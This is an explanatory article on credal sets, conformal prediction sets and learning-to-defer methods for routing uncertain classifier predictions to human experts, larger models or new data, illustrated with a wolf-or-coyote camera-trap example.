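# Deferring indeterminate machine predictions to human experts, larger models or new data

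## What it means for a classifier to leave several classes open

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one class from a fixed list, such as a photograph to a species or a skin lesion to a diagnosis. Most modern classifiers, including neural networks, compute a probability for every class and choose the most probable one. This method always gives an answer, even when the training data are barely relevant to the case.

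Some classifiers compute a set of probability distributions over the classes instead of a single one. The theory of imprecise probability calls this a credal set, and every distribution in it is plausible for the case under the model. If the most probable class differs between distributions, the classifier may have no basis for choosing and may leave two or more classes open. A human expert or a larger model can then decide, the decision can wait for more information, or a person can pick from the remaining classes.

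### Dominance and the undominated classes

Suppose a forest camera photographs a grey animal at dusk, and three trained networks whose predictions can differ (an ensemble) have to label it wolf, coyote or dog.

| | Wolf | Coyote | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Second network | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Third network | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Lowest probability | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
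| Highest probability | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A credal set is usually a convex hull, so it contains the weighted averages of its members as well as the members themselves. The averages do not change the last two rows. The probability of a class is linear in the distribution, so its lowest and highest values always occur at the members (*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, 2026).

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) defines one class as dominating another if it is more probable under every distribution in the credal set. The definition suits zero-one loss, where a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. The expected loss of answering "wolf" is then 1 minus the probability of wolf, so the more probable class always has the lower expected loss. If mistaking a wolf for a dog were worse than the reverse, one would have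 to compare expected losses instead of probabilities.

Wolf dominates dog if the ratio of wolf's probability to dog's exceeds 1 under every network. The ratios are 11, 5.25 and 6, so wolf dominates dog and dog is ruled out. The ratios of wolf to coyote are 1.38, 0.84 and 2, so wolf does not dominate coyote, because 0.84 is below 1. Coyote does not dominate wolf either, since those ratios are 0.73, 1.19 and 0.5. Wolf and coyote are therefore both undominated, meaning that no other class is more probable than either of them under every network's distribution. A prediction that leaves two or more undominated classes is indeterminate.

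Averaging the three networks with equal weights gives about (0.52, 0.40, 0.08), so wolf wins, but coyote would win if the second network had three quarters of the weight. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (Corani and Antonucci, 2012) describes classifiers designed to handle this sensitivity. They are ensembles of Bayesian networks rather than neural networks, and the prior weight of each member can vary freely above a floor of 0.01. When the most probable class changes with the weights, the classifier returns all the undominated classes, since "there is no available information to rank them". In the paper's experiments, versions that used a single set of weights, as averaging does, lost accuracy on these cases, while the credal versions returned small sets that were highly accurate.

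Two classes can sometimes be compared using only their lowest and highest probabilities. Dog never exceeds 0.10 and wolf never falls below 0.42, so wolf is always more probable than dog. When the intervals overlap, they are not enough to show whether one class always leads. For example, if two networks give wolf, coyote and dog probabilities of (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), the intervals for wolf and coyote overlap, yet wolf leads under both networks and every average of them. Some methods keep only the intervals. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes one that uses the "box", the set of all distributions whose class probabilities stay within their intervals. The box contains the convex hull and often many other distributions. In this example it includes (0.40, 0.45, 0.15), under which coyote leads, so a classifier using the box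 would leave both classes open, while one using the hull would answer "wolf". For the photograph at dusk, the box and the hull give the same answer.

An undominated class need not be the most probable class under any network. Suppose one network assigns three classes the probabilities (0.65, 0.05, 0.30) and another assigns them (0.05, 0.65, 0.30). The third class stays open because each of the other two is less probable than it under one of the networks. But it is not the most probable class under either network or under any weighted average of the two.

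### Where the credal sets come from

An ensemble is the simplest source of a set of plausible models, but separately trained networks tend to end up close to the same best-fitting solution, so the set can be too narrow. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025) instead count a model as plausible if its likelihood is at least a fraction α of the best model's. A model's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gives to the true labels in the training data. To approximate this set, they train ensemble members that stop at different relative likelihoods. They start the members from extreme and opposed predictions so that the set begins wide and shrinks with training.

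*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) derives a probability interval for each class from a single trained model. The method adds a constant to the raw score of one class, raising or lowering it until the likelihood of the training data has dropped to the fraction α. The class's probabilities at the two stopping points are the ends of its interval, and the procedure repeats for each class. Because it needs no retraining, the method works on large pretrained models that would be impractical to train several times.

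A lower α admits more distributions, and adding distributions can only remove dominance relations between classes. A classifier may therefore leave many cases open because α is set low rather than because the photographs are difficult.

A classifier can use a credal set without leaving several classes open. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) builds the set in a single pass through a network, making it wide where there are few similar training cases, and then converts it into one distribution chosen to limit the worst losses. Leaving classes open makes sense when the case can then go to a human expert or a larger model, or when new data can be collected.

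### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

There is another, much more common way to end up with several labels. Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled cases to build prediction sets, which are sets of candidate labels given out in place of one label, so that they contain the true label at a chosen average rate. The share of cases in which the set does contain the true label is its coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. With a target of 90% and 500 held-out photographs it goes like this:

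1. Train the classifier, keeping the 500 labelled photographs out of training.
2. Score each held-out photograph as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to its true class. A high score marks a bad miss.
3. Sort the scores and take the 451st smallest as the threshold. (The position is 0.9 × 501, rounded up. The extra one accounts for the new case.)
4. For a new photograph, score every class in the same way and put into the set each class whose score does not exceed the threshold.

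This rule can be applied to the average of the three networks, (0.52, 0.40, 0.08). With a threshold of 0.65, a class would need a probability of at least 0.35, so the set would be wolf and coyote. A threshold of 0.55 would include only wolf, and one of 0.95 would include wolf, coyote and dog.

The guarantee depends on one assumption, that the held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*). The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks, so the chance that it falls among the first 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. The classifier doesn't have to be good. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even scores made of random noise would give valid coverage, though the sets would be useless. The guarantee breaks when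 the cases change, for example when the camera is moved to a forest with different animals.

The 90% is also an average over cases. If four fifths of the photographs were easy and their sets contained the truth 97.5% of the time, the sets for the remaining fifth could contain it only 60% of the time and the average would still be 90%. Hullman and colleagues complain that applied papers sometimes describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, which split conformal prediction does not provide. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) measured how large the gap between average and individual coverage can get, using data where several annotators labelled each case and treating the spread of their votes as an approximation of the true probabilities. On one dataset, the simple score used above achieved 90.0% coverage overall, but the set held labels with a combined probability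 of 90% or more in only about 74% of cases.

### How the two sets differ

A conformal set and an undominated set can contain the same classes, and for the photograph at dusk both may well be "wolf or coyote". The undominated set depends on how the order of the classes differs among distributions, whereas the conformal set depends on how much probability each class receives compared with what true classes received in the held-out cases.

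Either the undominated set or the conformal set can be the larger one. If all three networks gave (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), wolf would dominate coyote and the undominated set would contain only wolf, even though the networks' probabilities imply that "wolf" would be wrong half the time. A conformal set with the threshold at 0.65 would include both wolf and coyote. In the original example, with the threshold at 0.55, the conformal set contains only wolf, but the undominated set also includes coyote because the networks disagree.

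An undominated set has no built-in coverage guarantee. Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, call a credal set valid if it contains the true distribution for the case. If the three networks' credal set were valid, the animal would be a wolf or a coyote with a probability of at least 0.90, since the probability of dog never exceeds 0.10. This would hold for this photograph, not merely on average. But validity does not guarantee 90% coverage for undominated sets in general. In an example from the same paper, class A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C at most 0.1. The set {A, B} contains the true class at least 90% of the time, but A dominates B, so the undominated set is just {A}, and its coverage may be as low as 60%.

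Validity is a strong assumption. For cases where it can't be justified, Javanmardi and colleagues use calibration cases with known label distributions (for example, from many annotators per case) to decide how cautious their prediction sets must be. The guarantee then holds with high probability over the draw of those calibration cases. Their prediction sets are the smallest that meet a coverage requirement under every distribution in the credal set, so they are defined differently from the set of undominated classes.

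*Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (2025) proves that a conformal set equals a region derived from a credal set. That credal set is built from the conformal scores, however, and the result does not extend the conformal guarantee to credal sets built from an ensemble. Most experiments on human decisions that gave people several labels used conformal sets, so their results apply to undominated sets only by analogy.

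### Two kinds of uncertainty

Whether and how an open case can be closed depends partly on why it is open. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might be equally unsure about both, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while nothing could tell them the result of the toss in advance.

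The dictionary case is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data or a better model could reduce. The coin is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much training data there is, as long as the recorded features stay the same. In the wildlife survey, a coat pattern that rarely appears in the training photographs creates epistemic uncertainty, while a blurred silhouette that fits wolves and coyotes equally well creates aleatoric uncertainty.

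Under that definition, which classes stay open depends on the recorded features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the data contain one feature and separate cleanly once a second is added. A measurement of the animal's tracks might likewise separate the classes that its silhouette leaves open. But a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so adding features raises epistemic uncertainty.

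A single probability distribution does not separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. It gives heads a probability of 0.5 both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin about which nothing is known. A credal set distinguishes the two cases by giving the first coin the single value 0.5 and the second the whole range from 0 to 1. Hofman and colleagues note in the *probly* paper that conformal prediction cannot clearly separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

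An indeterminate prediction does not always reflect epistemic uncertainty. If two networks give (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.49, 0.50, 0.01), wolf and coyote both stay open even though the networks' predictions are almost identical. Both networks find the two classes about equally likely, and more training data would do little to change that. Identifying epistemic uncertainty therefore requires looking at the width of the probability intervals as well as the number of classes left open.

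### Abstaining and deferring

The oldest response to an uncertain case is to give no answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys classifiers that can do this and distinguishes two reasons for it. Ambiguity rejection covers cases where the model cannot recover the relation between features and class, for instance because the classes overlap. Novelty rejection covers cases that differ too much from the training data. If a classifier's only classes were wolf, coyote and dog, a photograph of a fox would belong to the second group, because all three classes would be wrong however carefully the classifier ranked them.

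In plain abstention, the model withholds an answer and the case goes no further, usually at a fixed penalty. In deferral, the model passes the case to another decision maker, human or machine, to answer. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) formalizes the difference through the loss on cases the model doesn't answer. A rejecting model incurs a constant loss on these cases, while a deferring model incurs the other decision maker's loss. The two problems are equivalent if the other decision maker's loss is the same for every case. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) likewise treats abstention as the special case of deferral with one expert and a constant penalty.

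Real decision makers are rarely that uniform. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented form. If the doctor who receives such cases is even worse at recognising that form, patients would do better with the model's uncertain answer than if it abstained. The doctor may also have information that the model lacks, such as the results of further tests, or may be biased against some group of patients. These factors all affect whether the model should hand over the case, but its own uncertainty doesn't measure any of them.

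Asking an expert also has a cost. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), which deals with numerical predictions and allows the expert to be a human or another model, defines the cost of a decision as its loss plus any consultation fee. Consulting is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the fee. Suppose "wolf" is wrong for 45% of photographs like the one at dusk, and a biologist errs on 10% of them. Asking the biologist reduces the expected number of errors by 0.35 per photograph, so it is worthwhile at any fee below the value of that reduction. A volunteer who errs on half of the photographs would increase the expected number of errors, so is not worth asking even for free.

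The photograph could go to the biologist or to a larger network that uses more compute. The second option is called a cascade, a sequence of models ordered from least to most compute, in which each model passes on the cases it should not answer. Someone could also collect more data on the same animal, such as a second photograph or a cast of its tracks, which is called feature acquisition. Active learning, which means choosing which unlabelled examples to have labelled for training, would come too late for this animal but could leave fewer open cases next season. Whoever finally decides could also receive the words "wolf or coyote" with the picture, on the theory that people choose better from a short list than with a single suggested label.

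## Deciding which response a case deserves

Asking the biologist about the photograph taken at dusk has an expected loss under every distribution in the credal set, just as answering "wolf" does, so the test that compares classes can also compare responses.

Suppose that a wrong label costs 1 and that the biologist now errs on 15% of such photographs. These are the expected costs for two possible consultation fees:

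| | First network | Second network | Third network | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "wolf" | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Answer "coyote" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Ask, fee 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ask, fee 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The expected loss from asking the biologist is the same under all three networks because the example assumes one error rate for every species. A biologist who mislabelled 25% of coyotes but only 10% of wolves and dogs would err with a probability of 0.16, 0.175 or 0.145, depending on the network.

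At a fee of 0.10, asking has a lower expected loss than either answer under all three networks. At a fee of 0.35, asking has a lower expected loss than "wolf" under the second network but a higher one under the other two. The expected loss of "coyote" is never lower than that of asking, so it can be ruled out. At this fee, the credal set doesn't determine whether to defer.

### When the networks disagree about deferral

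This problem does not arise with a single distribution. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* shows that if handing over a case incurs a loss of c, handing it over is the best response whenever the most probable class has a probability of at most 1 − c. Averaging the three networks gives wolf a probability of 0.52, which is above 1 − 0.50, so the best response under the averaged distribution is to answer "wolf".

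The main alternative, Γ-maximin, compares worst cases. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) defines it as choosing the action with the highest worst-case expected utility over the credal set. Answering "wolf" has an expected loss of up to 0.58 and asking has a loss of 0.50, so under this rule the photograph goes to the biologist.

The two rules differ only for fees between about 0.33 and 0.43. Below 0.25, asking is the cheapest response under every network, and above 0.43, "wolf" is cheaper than asking under every network. Between those fees, asking is the better choice up to about 0.33 under the averaged network and up to 0.43 under the worst-case rule.

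Averaging gives the lowest cost in the long run if the weights are right, but equal weights are usually just a convention. At a fee of 0.35, asking would be the better choice if the second network had about half the weight instead of a third. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) makes the same point with a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%. The best of six bets on the coin changes twice within that range, at 40% and at two thirds, so the choice of bet depends on which probability one arbitrarily settles on.

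The worst-case rule avoids this, but it can select a safe option even when choosing at random between other options has a better expected result in every case. One of Troffaes's bets pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and the worst-case rule selects it. Yet it is not the best bet at any probability of heads, and choosing at random between two of the others, with chances of 20% and 80%, has an expected payoff of 2.40 either way. The rule can make the same mistake with deferral. At a fee of 0.40, asking costs 0.55, and the rule still prefers it to "wolf". But labelling the photograph "wolf" with a probability of 60% and "coyote" with a probability of 40% has an expected cost of 0.510, 0.548 or 0.520, depending on the network, all of which are below 0.55.

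A stricter test, E-admissibility, keeps only the actions that are best under at least one distribution. It rules out both Troffaes's safe bet and asking the biologist at a fee of 0.40. But it often keeps several actions. At a fee of 0.35, for example, both asking and answering "wolf" pass.

Löhr and colleagues defend deciding by the worst case when mistakes are severe, but a worst-case expected loss is still an average over outcomes, so it can be low even when a rare outcome is disastrous. Their rule therefore applies Γ-maximin only to the part of each loss above a threshold, which they tune on held-out data to minimize the average of the worst losses (the worst 5%, for example). They tested it on a simulated drive where the short route had a better expected reward than a detour but ended in a crash about 27% of the time. The agent with credal sets never crashed. An agent that was equally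 averse to bad outcomes but used a single estimate took the short route as long as its data contained no crash, because it estimated the danger as zero.

On medical images, the method's worst losses were no higher than those of the risk-averse baselines at any level of image corruption. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs when there was little corruption and lower when there was a lot. Neither experiment included an expert, so the results support using the worst-case rule to choose among answers, but only indirectly support using it to decide whether to ask an expert.

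A cruder option is to defer whenever the calculation is inconclusive, regardless of what the expert charges. The procedure in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) computes a lower and an upper bound on the total uncertainty of a prediction, and returns a set of labels only if the upper bound does not exceed a chosen threshold. If the threshold falls between the two bounds, the procedure abstains.

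Averaging seems the better rule for a survey of thousands of photographs in which all errors are equally bad. The worst-case rule makes more sense where one error can do lasting harm, but its result depends on how the credal set was built. Lowering α, the likelihood threshold for counting a model as plausible, can raise the worst-case loss from answering but never reduce it, while the loss from asking stays at 0.50. The choice of α therefore partly determines the deferral rate under the worst-case rule.

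### Matching the response to the cause

The 15% error rate is an average over photographs, and it may be far off for a photograph whose prediction is indeterminate because the picture itself is ambiguous. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who must decide at once. It matters when one can refuse or delay the decision, or act to reduce the uncertainty.

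For another photograph, all three networks give (0.50, 0.50, 0), so answering has an expected loss of 0.50 under each. If the pixels fit wolves and coyotes equally well, a larger network will also be wrong half the time, and running it is a waste, though it could help if all three networks missed a cue. A biologist who sees only the picture would also be wrong half the time, so the expected loss of deferring would be 0.50 plus the fee, instead of 0.15 plus the fee. A second photograph taken from the side, or a biologist who knows which species lives in that valley, may settle the matter. The networks disagree on the original photograph, which suggests that a better model might get more information from the same pixels.

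*JUCAL* (2026) turns this into general advice on collecting data. Labelling more training examples is more promising if epistemic uncertainty dominates across a set of cases, while measuring additional features is more promising if aleatoric uncertainty dominates and there are good candidate features.

*Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to individual cases. Its algorithm starts with the cheapest kind of data and builds a conformal set. If the set contains one class, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it requests the next kind of data for that case if aleatoric uncertainty is larger than epistemic uncertainty, and labels for similar training examples if not. If the set still contains several classes after the algorithm has used every kind of data, it makes no prediction.

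A test of this approach on insects used photographs first, then location and finally DNA. With 20,000 training examples, the model using photographs and location was right 59.0% of the time overall. Only 327 of 4,000 test insects received a single-class set, and the model was right on 89.9% of these. This is below the 95% coverage target, which applies only to all cases together. With DNA and only 1,000 training examples, 2,353 insects received a single-class set, and the model was right on 97.8% of them.

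Extra data helped only when it was relevant to the classes in question. In hospital records, the model found none of the *E. coli* infections from basic patient data, 2% after blood tests were added and 40% after microbiological cultures were added. For hypertension the figures were 21%, 30% and 27%, so the cultures added nothing. Hoarau and colleagues trained these models on random samples of various sizes. Their results show that more labels and more kinds of data can both help, but are weaker evidence on whether comparing the two uncertainties identifies which of these a given case needs.

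That comparison has a deeper problem. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that some uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge but does not shrink with any amount of ordinary training data. In the wildlife survey, suppose all the training photographs come from the mainland and the camera moves to an island where every grey canid belongs to one species, but nobody knows which. More mainland photographs would not help, but identifying one grey canid on the island would reveal the species of them all. Young therefore separates three causes of uncertainty: chance, too little data of the same kind, and data from the wrong place.

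Ensemble disagreement is a poor guide to which of these causes is at work. In one experiment, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a noisy version of the island problem. As training went on, their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 on an entropy scale, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368, because the networks had all learned the same hedged prediction. Three networks that agree on (0.50, 0.50, 0) may do so because the picture is ambiguous or because they all lack the same information about the island.

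One method that Hoarau and colleagues tested looks at the labelled training cases nearest to the new one. If they are close but have different labels, the recorded features probably do not separate the classes. If they are all far away, the model lacks relevant examples.

| Why the case is open | What may close it | What is unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Few training photographs resemble it | An expert, or a model trained on more data (labelling similar photographs helps with later cases) | Labels for photographs unlike it |
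| The training photographs come from the wrong place | Identified animals from the new site, or an expert who knows the site | More photographs from the old sites |
| The picture fits both classes | A second photograph, tracks or a genetic test | A larger model reading the same picture |
| The true class is missing from the list | An expert who is free to name another class | Choosing among the open classes |
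| Experts disagree about the label | Physical evidence or an agreed definition | One more opinion of the same kind |

### When the experts disagree

Even experts may be unable to tell the classes apart. In *Measuring agreement among experts in classifying camera images of similar species*, Gooliaff and Hodges (2018) asked 27 biologists to label photographs of bobcats and Canada lynx, two similar cats that share part of their range. For 39% of 259 images, some experts chose "bobcat" while others chose "lynx". Agreement was moderate, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the experts labelled 40 of the images again ten weeks later, without being told the images were repeats, they changed many of their answers.

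The animals were in focus and close to the camera, so the images were better than many survey images. But the experts could not zoom in and did not know where the pictures were taken, as they normally would. Nobody knew the true species, so the study measures agreement rather than accuracy.

Thornton, King and colleagues (2019), in *Reassessing the success of experts and nonexperts*, disputed the finding. They argued that features such as the tail and paws are easy to see in most camera-trap images, and tested 56 undergraduates on 40 sets of photographs. Their answer key came from three people experienced in identifying the two species from images, so it could not reveal errors that experts share. Gooliaff and Hodges (2019), in *Error rates in wildlife image classification*, replied that similar species living in the same area are often hard to tell apart, and that studies should take extra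 measures to address this.

Other species may be even harder for experts to identify. *Linking camera-trap data to taxonomy*, a study of chipmunks, cites an experiment in which experts identified small and medium-sized mammals with only 44.5% accuracy where similar species occurred together. If the biologist were that unreliable on wolves and coyotes, asking would have an expected loss of 0.555 before any fee, which is higher than the expected loss of answering "wolf" under two of the three networks.

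Gooliaff and Hodges recommend consulting several experts and requiring physical or genetic evidence when the identification must be conclusive. Such evidence exists in principle because a cat has a species even if the picture doesn't show it. Some labels are themselves judgements, so no comparable evidence exists for them. Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, treat the distribution of annotators' labels as the prediction target. They use calibration cases with several annotations each to build a credal set that contains this distribution with a chosen probability. If total uncertainty is too high, they suggest withholding the set of labels and reporting which kind of uncertainty is responsible.

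In such cases, asking one expert amounts to sampling one vote from a panel. If the panel would split 60 to 40, a randomly chosen member disagrees with the majority 40% of the time, so a system that scores answers against the majority should set the expected loss from asking one expert at 0.40 plus the fee.

### An ordered procedure

1. Check whether the open classes call for different actions. If the survey only has to separate wild canids from dogs, "wild canid" is wrong with a probability of just 0.05, 0.08 or 0.10, and the case needs no expert. Caprio and colleagues used low, medium and high risk as the classes in their dermatology experiment, and two diagnoses at the same risk level would not need separating there.

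2. Identify the cause. Look at the nearest training cases and where they came from, ask whether the true class could be missing from the list, and find out whether experts have split on similar pictures. Then strike out the responses that cannot remove that cause.

3. Price the remaining responses under every distribution, including fees and delay. This takes an estimate of the expert's accuracy on cases of this kind, of the value of any further test, and of the running cost of a larger model. Allow for the expert not replying as well. If the biologist charges 0.10 per reply but misses the deadline for one photograph in five, and those photographs are labelled "wolf", deferral costs 0.29, 0.32 or 0.28 instead of 0.25. It is still cheaper than answering at once.

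4. Choose. Drop any response that another one beats under every distribution. If several are left, apply the average or the worst case, and settle on the rule before seeing the cases so that nobody can pick it to suit the outcome.

5. Set a fallback for when no response arrives in time. The averaged network and the worst-case rule both favour "wolf" over "coyote", so "wolf" is the natural default. *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (2025) considers an employer who must either call an applicant back or not, and proposes choosing at random when the data leave both options open. For the photograph, answering "wolf" 53% of the time and "coyote" otherwise would lower the worst-case cost from 0.58 to 0.54, but raise the average cost from 0.48 to 0.54. A survey can often avoid the choice by recording "wolf or coyote" and leaving the animal out of the counts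 for each species. A doctor with a patient waiting usually cannot, and needs a default treatment that does tolerably well under either diagnosis.

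## Training a system to hand cases to a human expert

The choice between answering and asking depends on the biologist's chance of being right about this particular photograph, which nobody knows in advance. Learning to defer means training a rule that decides, case by case, whether the model or an expert should answer. The rule learns from the expert's past answers, so each training case needs the features x, the true label y and the expert's label m.

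### The deferral loss and the optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions. The classifier h picks a label, and the rejector r is 0 if the model answers and 1 if the case goes to the expert. If consulting the expert costs a fee c(x), the expected loss of the pair is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + (1{m ≠ y} + c(x)) · 1{r(x) = 1} ],

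where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

For each x, the comparison is the same as before, between the expected loss of the model's best answer and that of asking. The difference is that the expert's chance of being right now depends on the case. The optimal rule is to defer when

P(m = y | x) − c(x) ≥ the highest class probability given x.

The left-hand side includes any accuracy that the expert gains from information missing from x.

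This rule differs from deferring whenever the model is unsure. Here are three photographs with a fee of 0.05:

| | Model's highest class probability | Biologist's chance of being right | Chance less fee | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred silhouette | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Answer |
| Clear picture, rare coat | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Ask |
| Clear picture, wolf-like dog | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 | Ask |

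A system that defers whenever its highest probability is below 0.60 would send the first two photographs to the biologist, for a total expected loss of 0.95. The optimal rule sends the last two, for a total of 0.75. Both use two consultations, but the first system wastes one on a photograph that the biologist can't read either.

Low confidence is enough to decide when to defer only in special cases, such as when the second decision maker is equally likely to err on every case, so that deferral is equivalent to abstention. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which studies pairs of models, shows that deferring on low confidence can fail if the second model is a specialist or if the relation between features and labels changes after training. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the optimal rule to language-model programs that act in several steps,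 and notes that deferral can recover the most before the program takes an irreversible step.

### Surrogate losses

A network learns by making small changes to its weights that reduce the loss. The deferral loss counts mistakes, so a small change usually leaves it unchanged and gives no direction for improvement. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose minimum leads to the same decisions as minimizing the deferral loss.

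Mozannar and Sontag give the network one more output, "defer", alongside its classes. A softmax function converts the scores of all the outputs into positive shares q that sum to 1, and the loss on a training case is

−log q(y) − 1{m = y} · log q(defer).

The first term raises the share of the true class. The second raises the share of "defer", but only on cases the expert got right. After training, the system chooses the output with the largest share.

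With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, each class's share is its probability divided by 1 + p, where p is the expert's chance of being right, and the share of "defer" is p/(1 + p). For the photograph at dusk, suppose the averaged probabilities of (0.52, 0.40, 0.08) are correct and the biologist is right 85% of the time. The shares are then 0.28 for wolf, 0.22 for coyote, 0.04 for dog and 0.46 for "defer", so the photograph goes to the biologist. Dividing all four probabilities by 1.85 does not change their order, so the largest share gives the optimal decision when asking the expert carries no penalty.

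The general version of the loss can include a fee for deferring. With a fee of 0.10, the "defer" term has a weight of 0.90 instead of 1 when the expert is right. When the expert is wrong, the weight of every class, including the wrong ones, increases by 0.10. "Defer" then has the largest expected weight exactly when the expert's chance of being right, minus 0.10, exceeds the highest class probability.

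The shares are less reliable as estimates of how good the expert is. If q is the share given to "defer", the estimate of p, the probability that the expert is right, is q/(1 − q). A share of 0.46 gives 0.85, but if the trained network overshoots and outputs 0.55, the result is 1.22, which is not a probability. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) describes this problem and compares the softmax loss with a one-versus-all loss, which treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question: is this a wolf, is this a coyote, will the expert be right? A logistic function maps each score to a number between 0 and 1, so the estimate of the expert's accuracy is always a valid probability.

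The drawback is that the class probabilities no longer have to sum to 1, although each animal belongs to only one species. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) uses a softmax for the classes and a separate logistic output for each expert. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, this loss did better than the cross-entropy form in all 36 matched comparisons. The tests involved several experts, which makes the cross-entropy form harder to train because each additional correct expert increases the weight of the training case.

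### Training together or in two stages

Mozannar and Sontag use a constructed example to argue for training the classifier and the rejector together. The data contain two groups, and the expert is always right about the larger one. The classifier can only draw a straight boundary between the classes. If it is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and probably separates the classes in neither. Training it with the rejector allows it to fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

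Two-stage training gives up this advantage. It first trains a classifier in the usual way, then keeps it fixed and learns only who should answer each case. This is often the only practical option when the classifier is a large pretrained model or a commercial product that the user can't retrain. The second-stage loss still counts mistakes, so it needs a surrogate too.

### What consistency guarantees

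A surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the deferral loss. The cross-entropy and one-versus-all losses both have this property. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data and assumes a search over all possible functions, while a real network can represent only some of them.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) discuss two guarantees that take the available class of models into account. The first, realizable consistency, requires that minimizing the surrogate loss find a model that makes no mistakes together with the expert, whenever the class contains one. Earlier work had shown that the cross-entropy and one-versus-all losses can lack this property. The second guarantee bounds how far the deferral loss can be from its best value within the class, given how far the surrogate loss is from its own best value. Neither guarantee implies the other, and Mao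 and colleagues construct a surrogate loss for several experts that has both.

A loss with every theoretical guarantee can still train a system badly. Montreuil and colleagues show that one consistent loss for several experts rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right and lowers the others' scores, so a rare specialist may never be sent any cases. Consistency also doesn't guarantee that the estimated probabilities are accurate after training on a few thousand cases, or that the expert will perform as well later.

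### Comparing the cases that suit the model and the expert

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, start instead by asking what data a fixed classifier would do well on. They reweight the data to lower the classifier's loss, with a penalty for moving too far from the original distribution. The best reweighting multiplies each case's weight by exp(−loss/γ), up to a constant, where a smaller γ makes the weights fall faster as the loss rises. They do the same for the expert and defer when the ratio of the classifier's weight to the expert's is below a threshold.

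For the photograph at dusk, the classifier's expected loss is 0.48 and the biologist's is 0.15. With γ = 0.5, their weights are 0.38 and 0.74, a ratio of 0.52. This is below 0.82, the threshold for a fee of 0.10, so the photograph goes to the biologist. In this form, the method always agrees with the standard rule.

However, expected losses depend on the true class probabilities, and a training photograph usually has only one label. The practical version therefore averages exp(−loss/γ) instead of the loss. Each training case appears twice, with one weight based on the classifier's loss and the other on the expert's. A second, smaller model learns to tell the two copies apart, and its output is the deferral score. The expert's answers are necessary only during training, and the operator can change the deferral rate by moving the threshold.

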